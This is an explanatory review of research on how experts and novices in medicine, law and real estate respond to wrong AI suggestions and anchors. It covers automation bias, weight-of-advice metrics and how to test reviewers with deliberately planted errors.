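# How experts and novices handle wrong AI suggestions, and how expert judgement drifts toward average answers

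## What a reviewer of AI suggestions does, and two ways the review fails

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential judgements often have a person review its suggestions, which may be answers, scores, labels or drafts. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion and gives the final answer. In medicine, the reasons for this are partly legal. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that nobody has settled who is liable for a machine's error, so the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. The arrangement works only if the reviewer catches the system's mistakes and still contributes their own judgement, and a reviewer can do either one without the other.

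*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

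The study did not use a real AI product, and a system that errs on 12 cases in 40 may be worse than one a hospital would buy. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the fall in accuracy combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group gave a wrong category more often than the right one.

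### The four outcomes

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Correct answer, whether or not the reviewer checked | Under-reliance, if the reviewer keeps a wrong answer |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught, though the replacement may also be wrong |

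Suppose a mammogram belongs in category 4, a suspicious finding, but the AI system suggests category 2, a benign one. A radiologist who enters 2 has over-relied on the system, and one who enters 4 has caught the error. A third might enter 3, rejecting the suggestion but still giving a wrong answer, possibly because seeing the 2 lowered their rating. If the system instead correctly suggests 4 and the radiologist stays with 2, the radiologist has under-relied on it, which is as bad for the patient as accepting the wrong 2.

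Accepted correct suggestions are the hardest outcome to interpret, because a careful reviewer and an inattentive one would both accept them. Overall accuracy can therefore look respectable even when no one is checking the suggestions. On the 40 mammograms with mixed suggestions, for example, a radiologist who approved every suggestion without checking it would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70%.

### Automation bias and anchoring

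Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened to an answer, but not why. A reviewer may examine a wrong suggestion closely and still accept it because they don't know enough to see the fault. Automation bias is the narrower case in which a reviewer accepts the machine's output instead of checking it, even though evidence against it is available. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

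The review can fail in two ways. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, such as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that the software left unmarked on a scan. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, such as a harmless vessel marked as an aneurysm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured errors of commission in small groups of 30 readings each. Inexperienced readers rated 19 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both conditions.

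The opposite of automation bias is algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject an automated system's suggestions. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, discusses both. Algorithmic aversion leads to under-reliance when the rejected suggestion was right.

Anchoring is a different process, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it, whether or not the value is right. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune, in an experiment that Plous describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Participants watched the wheel stop at 65 or 10, said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% after a 65 and 25% after a 10, so the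 wheel's number influenced the estimates even though nobody had accepted it as the answer.

Rosbach and colleagues measured both processes in one experiment. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with more than 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, a pathologist who had been correct alone gave a wrong estimate after a wrong AI suggestion. Anchoring was far more widespread. In a statistical model of all the final estimates, the AI system's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the pathologist's own first estimate.

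Two made-up cases show how the two measures can differ. A pathologist estimates 20% alone, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30%. If the true value is 20%, the answer has crossed the 25% threshold and counts as an error. On the next image, the same pathologist estimates 50%, sees 70% and settles on 60%. Both estimates moved 10 points, halfway to the suggestion, which researchers would score as a weight of advice of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The second estimate stayed above 25%, so a count of accepted errors includes only the first case.

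Moving toward a suggestion is not in itself a mistake, since it is sensible to give some weight to a source that is usually informative. The pathologists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI system than without it. Part of the 7% is also probably ordinary variation between two readings of the same image, which can't be separated out because the pathologists never repeated the task without AI.

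Fixing one of these failures may not fix the other. A reviewer can accept a wrong answer only when the system makes a mistake, and someone who knows the right answer can point out that mistake. But a reviewer's answer can move partway toward the suggestion in any case, even when the suggestion is good. This shift is rarely visible in a single answer, but it can be seen when several reviewers get the same suggestion and their answers become more alike.

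Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, extends the point to written work. A scientist who asks an AI system for comments on a grant proposal may be good at spotting wrong comments, but noticing that the comments have changed which problems seem worth attention takes a different ability. The scientist could reject every proposed change and still end up working on different questions. Requarth concedes that this is an argument by analogy, since no one has yet tracked whether scientists who use AI in their own field shift in this way.

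### What "expert" can mean

Studies of AI suggestions define "expert" in different ways, and their results depend on the definition. This complicates the seemingly natural answer to both failures, which is to appoint experts.

Years of experience are the easiest measure of expertise to collect. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to report theirs in four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and found that those with more experience relied less on the AI system. But years of experience don't measure how well someone does the particular task.

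A credential or stage of training is more closely tied to skill at the task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation with residents at an earlier stage. In malignant cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage group's diagnostic accuracy, while the advanced group's accuracy held steady. Part of that difference may reflect an existing gap in skill, since early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI suggestion was correct.

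Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. An organisation that chose its reviewers by test score might have picked those six. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the result does show that skill at a task is separate from the ability to resist a machine's output.

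Self-rating is weaker still, and its meaning depends on when reviewers are asked. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI system, while those who were confident while using it relied on it more. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they feel would need to know whether the answer describes their confidence with or without the AI.

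How well a reviewer's knowledge fits the task also matters. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, recorded experience of classifying mammograms separately from experience with AI tools. A senior radiologist on the project had warned that earlier detection software had disappointed many colleagues, who might distrust any successor. Long experience of that sort could make a reviewer quicker to reject right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Research on bargaining also distinguishes between kinds of expertise. Very precise asking prices influence amateurs more than round ones do, but they can backfire with experts. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* examined whether this is because experts have general negotiating skill or because they know the prices of the object being sold.

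One person can be an expert on some of these measures and a novice on others. A radiologist who has read chest X-rays for twenty years is an expert by experience and credentials, but may judge a mammogram less well than a resident who finished a breast imaging rotation last month. A claim that "experts" resist wrong suggestions, or fail to, therefore means little without the measure used to define "expert".

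### Experts and anchors before AI

Psychologists showed that professionals are open to anchoring long before AI systems offered suggestions. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published the best-known field experiment in 1987. They asked estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to value one of two houses, officially appraised at $74,900 and $135,000. Each agent had twenty minutes to walk through the house and received a ten-page packet of the material agents normally use, including details of nearby houses for sale and recent sales. The packets for a given house differed only in the listing price, which was 11 to 12% below the official appraisal, 4% below, 4% above, or 11 to 12% above.

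Plous gives the agents' mean appraisals of the more expensive house, from which the last column follows:

| Listing price | Mean appraisal | Appraisal below listing price by |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $5,696 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $3,128 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $14,859 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $21,146 |

The mean appraisal rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, which were $30,000 apart. That is about 49 cents for each extra dollar of listing price. Most of the rise came between the two lowest prices, and agents who saw $139,900 appraised the house slightly lower than those who saw $129,900. The agents also named a selling price to advertise, a reasonable price to pay and the lowest offer they would accept as sellers. These rose by between $12,682 and $15,864 from the lowest listing price to the highest. In every group the mean appraisal was below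 the listing price, so the agents did judge the price too high, but they did not adjust far enough away from it.

Few of them seem to have known this. When the researchers asked for the three considerations that had mattered most, only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous allows that some were reluctant to admit using it, but thinks many were unaware that they had. Northcraft and Neale also gave the task to students. According to Requarth, the agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, were as strongly anchored as the students, and the main difference was that the students admitted the influence while the agents largely denied it. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, again found that the agents were strongly influenced. Their anchoring index was 67%, meaning that the gap between two groups' estimates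 was 67% of the gap between the prices they saw.

A listing price carries information, since somebody who knew the property presumably set it, so agents in the house-price experiments who gave it some weight may have been reasoning well. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, 2006) removed that possibility. Its participants were German junior lawyers with some experience in criminal courts. Each read the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, together with the relevant passages of the penal code, and then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always three or nine months on probation. The lawyers wrote the number on their questionnaires before they passed sentence.

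Those who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences. A popular account on interest.co.nz puts the averages at about eight months after a nine and five months after a three, though it wrongly describes the junior lawyers as judges. If those rounded figures are right, a six-month difference in the roll changed the sentence by about three months. Yet *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, reports that 79% of the lawyers said afterwards that the number had been irrelevant to their decision.

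Seniority did not reduce the bias. In a companion experiment, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. The instructions told them that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, but they still gave higher sentences when it was nine months than when it was three. In an earlier study of a rape case, judges considered a demand of 34 or 12 months from a computer science student who played the prosecutor. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that the resulting sentences differed by almost eight months. According to Englich, experienced judges in these studies differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain of their judgements, which were just as biased. In one of the studies, she and her colleagues found no correlation between certainty and bias.

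The dice paper includes a test of how this happens. Between the roll and passing sentence, participants sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those with a high demand recognised the incriminating words faster than those with a low one. Englich's explanation is that a person who considers a high number, even to dismiss it, thinks of facts that would justify it, and those facts then come to mind most easily when she makes her judgement. If Englich is right, experts may even think of more such facts, because they know more reasons why a given figure could be correct.

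An AI suggestion is more informative than a roll of the dice, so a reviewer usually has good reason to consider it. These experiments cannot show how far a reviewer should move towards it. But it would be unwise to rely on reviewers' own reports of whether they were influenced, since most of the agents and lawyers who were swayed did not say so, and the experienced judges were the most confident. Anyone setting up a review of AI suggestions should test it with suggestions known to be wrong, choose reviewers based on evidence about the task at hand, check whether different reviewers' answers are becoming more alike, and arrange the work so that reviewers can form their own judgement.

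## How to test whether reviewers reject wrong suggestions

A test of whether reviewers reject wrong suggestions needs a correct answer for every case, a known number of wrong suggestions, and the reviewers' answers both without AI and with the suggestions shown. It also needs a comparison group that answers the same cases twice without seeing any suggestions.

### Setting up the test

Reviewers answer unaided first because their own answers can't be worked out after they have seen the AI's suggestion. A reviewer whose final answer matches a wrong suggestion may have abandoned a right answer or never known it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when it is right. In 20 of the 22, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people, so their results are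 weak evidence of how an organisation's own specialists would do.

The two answers can come minutes or weeks apart. For the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to prescribe for 20 written cases. Each GP typed a prescription, saw the advice of a simulated computer system and could then revise. In this design, an answer changes only if the reviewer decides to change it. But a doctor who has just chosen a prescription may be reluctant to drop it, and in many real reviews the suggestion is on the screen from the start. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the answers in their pathology experiment. This avoids that reluctance, but the second answer may then differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

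The correct answers should come from a source independent of both the reviewers and the AI system, and the organisers should settle them before looking at any results. This is harder for open-ended tasks. Goddard's GPs could write any prescription, so several raters had to judge which ones were acceptable, and they agreed 85% of the time. That much disagreement is a concern when the effect being measured occurs in only a few per cent of cases.

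The wrong suggestions should resemble mistakes that the real system makes, and ideally they should be about as common. A high error rate makes the test shorter, but it may make reviewers more vigilant, so the test could make a review look safer than it is. Goddard made 6 of the 20 suggestions wrong, three in cases of medium difficulty and three in hard ones. She chose 70% accuracy because an earlier paper had suggested that people become more vigilant and perform better below this level. She also found that earlier healthcare studies rarely stated how often their systems were right, which makes their results difficult to interpret.

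The comparison group answers the same cases twice, with the same interval between attempts, and sees no suggestions. The organisers score its second answers against the suggestions the other group saw. Some of these answers will appear to have moved toward a suggestion the reviewer never saw, and the organisers can subtract this apparent movement from the AI group's result.

### Choosing the denominator

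Suppose a reviewer works through 100 yes-or-no cases, 20 of them with wrong suggestions. She answered 15 of those 20 correctly on her own, but after seeing the suggestions, she changes 6 of the 15 to the wrong answer. A change from a correct answer to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion is called a negative consultation. Her 6 negative consultations are 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases with wrong suggestions, and 40% of the 15 errors she could have caught.

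| Answer alone | Final answer | Cases out of 20 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | She caught the error |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | The suggestion repeated her own mistake |

The 6% is the harm per case handled, and it will change if the system's accuracy changes. The 30% is the chance that a mistake by the system makes the reviewer give up a right answer. Only the 40% measures how well she keeps her right answers when the system is wrong. Its complement, 60%, is her catch rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this rate "relative self-reliance" and defines it as the number of right answers a reviewer kept against wrong advice, divided by the number she kept plus the number she gave up.

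Counting all 11 wrong final answers as over-reliance gives a fourth figure, 55%. This count includes the five cases in which the reviewer was wrong to begin with and the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and 10 of their 22 experiments use it.

The catch rate is not enough by itself, since a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would score 100%. The test also has to measure how she handles the 80 cases where the suggestion is right. Suppose she got 60 of these right and 20 wrong when working alone, then adopted the suggestion on 12 of the 20. Her "relative AI reliance", the share of these mistakes she corrected by adopting the suggestion, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her total score rises from 75 correct answers alone to 81 with AI, one more than she would have scored by approving every suggestion without reading the cases.

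Some researchers report only the "switch fraction", which is how often people adopt the AI's suggestion after first disagreeing with it. In the example, the reviewer first disagreed with 35 suggestions and switched on 18, a switch fraction of 51%. A worse reviewer could reach the same 51% by switching on all 15 of the wrong suggestions she had disagreed with and only 3 of the right ones, and she would finish with 63 correct answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that measures like this describe how much people rely on AI, but judging whether they rely on it appropriately requires separate figures for good and bad advice.

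Published rates use different denominators, and the difference is often easy to miss. Goddard's GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5.2% of all 520 cases, or 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Alone, the GPs were right about half the time. If that also held for the cases with wrong advice, they started with the right prescription in about 79 of them and switched to a wrong one in roughly 34% of those 79. Someone who compared the 5.2% with a 34% calculated this last way in another study might conclude that one group of doctors was far more careful, even though both groups behaved the same way.

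Rates may not be comparable even when they share a denominator. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate of negative consultations falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found in earlier medical studies, and they take this as a sign that the effect is robust across specialties. According to Goddard's thesis, the range comes from four studies, with rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of all cases. But these rates depend on how many suggestions were wrong. If the reviewer in the example had faced 10 wrong suggestions in 100 cases instead of 20, the same weakness would have produced a rate of 3%.

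The pathology figure has the same problem. It is based on 38 negative consultations in 560 estimates, from 28 people who each assessed 20 images. If the AI system put 5 of the images on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, the pathologists received 140 wrong suggestions and abandoned a right answer on 27% of them. If it put 10 images on the wrong side, they did so on 14%.

Some trials don't collect first answers and instead compare a group that receives wrong advice with one that receives none. Goddard pooled four of these, three on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on nurses checking drug orders. Participants made wrong decisions 54% of the time with wrong advice and 42% of the time with no advice. Most of the errors in the advised group would therefore probably have happened without the advice, but researchers with no comparison group would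 have attributed all of them to the computer.

### How many wrong suggestions to plant

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of errors the reviewer had a chance to catch. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected catch rate and d is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate a rate of 80% within 10 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 62 planted errors. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 246.

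Only wrong suggestions on cases the reviewer would have got right alone count toward the 62. If she would get three-quarters of the cases right alone, the organisers need to plant about 83 wrong suggestions. That requires 415 cases if one suggestion in five is wrong, and 1,660 if one in twenty is. Needing fewer cases is the practical argument for an artificially high error rate, despite its effect on vigilance.

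A test of a whole team can pool its reviewers' answers, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, as do answers to the same case. Sixty-two errors shared among ten reviewers therefore usually give a less precise estimate for the team than the formula implies, and you can learn very little from them about any one reviewer. Each of Goddard's GPs saw six wrong suggestions. A doctor who caught five of the six would have a catch rate of 83%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to nearly 100%.

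Experts are also hard to recruit. Goddard wanted 72 GPs, and in one round a mailing agency emailed 3,005. Only 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. She ended up with 26 complete sets of answers, so she had to drop her plan to test the effect of time pressure. An organisation can test its own staff more easily because it can spread the cases over several weeks.

### Measuring partial movement

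Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which captures partial movement toward a numerical suggestion, as follows:

weight of advice = (final answer − own estimate) / (suggestion − own estimate)

If a pathologist's own estimate is 40%, the suggestion is 20% and her final answer is 30%, she has moved halfway to the suggestion, so the weight is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5.

The formula has some awkward properties. It has no value when the suggestion equals the reviewer's own estimate, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when she moves away from the suggestion or past it. Many researchers cut off such values at 0 or 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version that always stays in range:

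normalised weight = |final − own| / (|final − suggestion| + |final − own|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. In the example this gives 10 / (10 + 10), again 0.5. The two measures agree whenever the final answer lies between the reviewer's own estimate and the suggestion, and disagree otherwise:

| Final answer (own estimate 40, suggestion 20) | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
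|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 (halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 (full adoption) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (past the suggestion) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 50 (away from the suggestion) | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row is a problem because a pathologist who moves away from the AI system's figure gets a positive score, as if she had partly followed it.

Results from other studies help show what counts as a large value. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, though moving halfway would generally have been rational if the advice was independent and well meant. GPs who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk had a mean weight of 0.54.

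### The pathology experiment

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff estimated tumour cells in 20 images of breast and colorectal cancer tissue. Fifteen of the 28 participants had more than 15 years' experience. The images came from collections in which individual cells were already labelled. In the second round, two weeks after the first, participants saw the AI system's estimate and its markings of the cells it had detected. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

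The AI system was real and had been trained on only one of the three image collections. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the pathologists saw the kind of mistakes a working system makes on unfamiliar images.

With AI, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. In 67 of the 560 estimates, a pathologist crossed the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing to agree with the AI system. However, only 29 of these changes corrected a mistake, while 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one (negative consultations).

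There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without, too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that the normalised weight averaged 0.62 in the negative consultations, compared with about 0.5 across all estimates. A higher average is expected in this group because an estimate had to cross the threshold to be included.

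To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a regression model that predicts each final estimate from the pathologist's own first estimate and the AI system's estimate. The weights were 0.55 for the pathologist's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. When two images had the same first estimate but AI estimates 10 points apart, the final estimates differed by 4.4 points on average. The weight on the AI estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

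The normalised weight fell by 0.06 for each step up the four experience bands, a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and the highest, though the lowest band had only two people. The weight was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, that pathologists felt when working alone, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point they felt when working with the AI system. Adopting the system's figure may have made them more confident, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that confidence makes people rely on AI.

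### How much of the movement came from the AI

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI system's estimates anchored the pathologists. But a pathologist who ignored the system could also have produced positive figures on these measures.

Retest noise alone makes the normalised weight positive. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and ignores a suggestion of 20%. Two weeks later, her estimate for the same image has drifted to either 45% or 35%. The normalised weight is 0.17 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, whereas the ordinary weight of advice is −0.25 or 0.25, which cancel out. If the suggestion equals her first estimate, any drift produces a normalised weight of exactly 0.5. An average of 0.51 therefore can't show how much of the movement was due to AI.

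The regression keeps track of direction, but it can show AI influence where there is none, because the pathologist's second reading and the AI system's estimate both track the truth. Even if she reads each image afresh and never looks at the AI figure, her second estimate will tend to be high when the AI figure is high, because both are high for images with many tumour cells. If her first estimate and the AI system's are equally accurate, with unrelated errors, and the images vary widely, the best prediction of her second reading is about halfway between the two. The regression would then give each a weight of about 0.5, although the AI had no influence.

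The weights of 0.55 and 0.44 are uncomfortably close to that. The AI system and the pathologists' first estimates were also similarly accurate. The AI system was closer to the truth in 297 of the 531 cases where one was closer than the other. A pathologist probably repeats some of her own errors, for example by consistently overestimating a certain kind of tissue. Repeated errors make her first estimate a better predictor of her second and lower the weight that the AI figure would get by coincidence. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent pathologists are, which this experiment did not measure.

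In a further analysis, the AI system's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues see the 0.30 as evidence that bad advice still anchors people. But this is inconclusive. Two independent readings could show a similar pattern, because whichever estimate is closer to the truth will also better predict a later reading.

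The same doubt applies to the effects of time pressure and experience. First estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so they would predict second estimates less well, which would raise the weight on the AI figure even if nobody relied on it more. Experienced pathologists may simply give more consistent answers, which would lower their normalised weight on the AI figure.

The AI probably still influenced the pathologists. Their average error fell in the second round, and repeating the task without feedback would probably not have reduced it. The direction of the finding is credible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

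A comparison group of pathologists who read the images twice without AI would resolve most of the uncertainty. Suppose their second answers showed a weight of 0.20 on the AI estimates, which they had never seen. About 0.24 of the 0.44 weight would then be due to seeing the suggestion. If 3% of this group's second answers changed from right to wrong on images where the AI system was wrong, the negative consultation rate attributable to AI would be about 4%. This need not require more recruits, because each pathologist could repeat a random half of the images with AI and the other half without it.

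### When following the suggestion is reasonable

Even when a study measures an AI's influence well, that influence may not be a bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this objection to a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI system was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. The system's real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%, and the researchers reversed eight of its predictions in the main task, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. They counted workers who followed the reversed predictions as anchored.

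Collins replies that these workers had good reason to trust the system, because the experimenters had given them a strong initial belief in its accuracy. A worker could have avoided following the wrong predictions only by ignoring advice that seemed to be right 85% of the time. In a second experiment with the same task, the conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people give good advice too little weight.

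Weight of advice measures how far a reviewer's answer moved toward the suggestion, so it can help check whether several reviewers are converging. It can't show on its own whether a reviewer moved the right amount. A weight of 0.5 may be too high or too low, depending on how good the suggestion is compared with the reviewer's own judgement. Negative consultations, in which a reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion, are real errors. But even a sensible reviewer will make some if she defers to a good system, so their number should be compared with the number of mistakes the system corrected.

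The objection applies least to the catch rate and relative AI reliance when they are used together, because they show whether a reviewer can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, whatever her general willingness to follow advice. Goddard's GPs did poorly at this. By the same rough estimate as before, they switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice about 34% of the time, and from a wrong answer to follow right advice about 38% of the time.

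Final accuracy is also a usable measure if the organisers compare it with the score for accepting every suggestion. The GPs improved from 50.4% correct to 58.3%, but the simulated system was right in 70% of cases, so they would have done better to accept everything. Collins could fairly call that too little reliance on the advice. It is also a failure of checking, because the GPs hardly distinguished good advice from bad when they changed their minds.

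The objection also applies to an organisation's own test. If the organisation exaggerates the system's accuracy, it will learn how reviewers respond to being misled. It should tell them the system's known error rate, and either keep the rate of planted errors close to that or tell them the higher rate.

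## Choosing reviewers: how far experience protects against wrong suggestions

Testing every possible reviewer with dozens of planted errors takes time, so many organisations will choose by experience instead, which they can see on a CV. In several experiments, people with different amounts of experience did the same task with a mix of right and wrong suggestions. The most experienced people generally handled the wrong suggestions better, but they usually still lost accuracy. Their advantage varied too much between experiments to sum up in a single figure.

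### The mammography experiment

The best-known of these experiments is the 2023 mammography study described earlier, in which 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues grouped their 27 radiologists by experience. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 11 were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and only 5 were very experienced, with an average of more than 15 years in the job. When the suggestions were right, accuracy was about 80% in every group. When they were wrong, it ranged from 19.8% among the inexperienced radiologists to 45.5% among the very experienced.

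The 80% is accuracy with AI, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared it with unaided reading, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% of the mammograms right on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

The missing baseline also makes the groups harder to compare. Similar scores with right suggestions don't show that the groups were equally skilled, because the suggestion supplied the answer. If the very experienced radiologists would have got more of the 12 difficult mammograms right without the AI, part of their 26-point lead over the inexperienced group reflects skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to the AI. Without unaided answers, nobody can calculate a catch rate for either group.

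The very experienced group's lead is probably not chance, despite the small numbers. Based on the spread of scores, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group and 34% to 57% for the very experienced one. Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience made a clear difference when the suggested category was too high, which makes a breast look more suspicious than it is. Their score for how strongly radiologists followed such suggestions averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

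The experiment shows that even radiologists with long experience can still be misled by wrong suggestions. It can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a hospital would lose with a real product, because the AI system was simulated.

### Experiments that recorded unaided answers

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Participants first answered without help from AI. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced a real AI system's decision, and finally the system's verdict with a percentage confidence. The system had performed well on its developers' test images, but it was right on only 12 of the experiment's 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital.

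On the nine examinations that the system got wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. More than half of each loss came after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the verdict. On the examinations that the system got right, the students gained 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers gained 14.7. The students gained no more from right suggestions even though they reported changing their minds more often, after 32.7% of verdicts compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers.

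The difference between 9.6 and 4.3 is less reliable than it looks. Each participant saw only three of the 21 examinations, and the percentages are averages across examinations. The "before" figures also count answers about individual images, while the "after" figures count one answer per examination. In the raw totals, the students went from 81 right answers out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a loss of 6 points, and the qualified radiographers went from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a loss of 4. The qualified group was more accurate throughout, but the difference was not statistically significant.

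In a larger experiment from Swedish primary care, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and physicians. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, as having fluid behind it, or as acutely infected. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented AI probabilities that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for 3. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the AI was fictitious, and grouped the results by years of clinical work.

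Hedman and colleagues summarised the harm in an "automation bias" ratio, and they take a value above 1 to mean that the AI misled people. The ratio fell with experience, from 1.4 for students to 1.2 for physicians with up to 5 years of clinical work, 1.1 for those with 6 to 10 years and 0.9 for those with 11 or more. The researchers conclude that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

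Their own counts contradict this. On the three images with wrong suggestions, participants gave up a right answer 174 times and kept one 148 times, which gives the reported overall ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1 therefore means that people gave up half of their right answers. The most experienced group, at 0.9, gave up about 47% of theirs and the students about 58%, so their catch rates were about 53% and 42%. Chance could produce even this 11-point gap, because it rests on roughly 57 right answers in the experienced group and 77 among the students.

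Some participants would have changed their answers even without a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion agreed with a correct first answer, participants still switched to a wrong answer within the same session in 284 of 3,132 cases (9%). That rate may have been higher on the three images with wrong suggestions, which were harder. A comparison group that saw the photographs twice without any AI would have shown how many of the changes after wrong suggestions to expect anyway.

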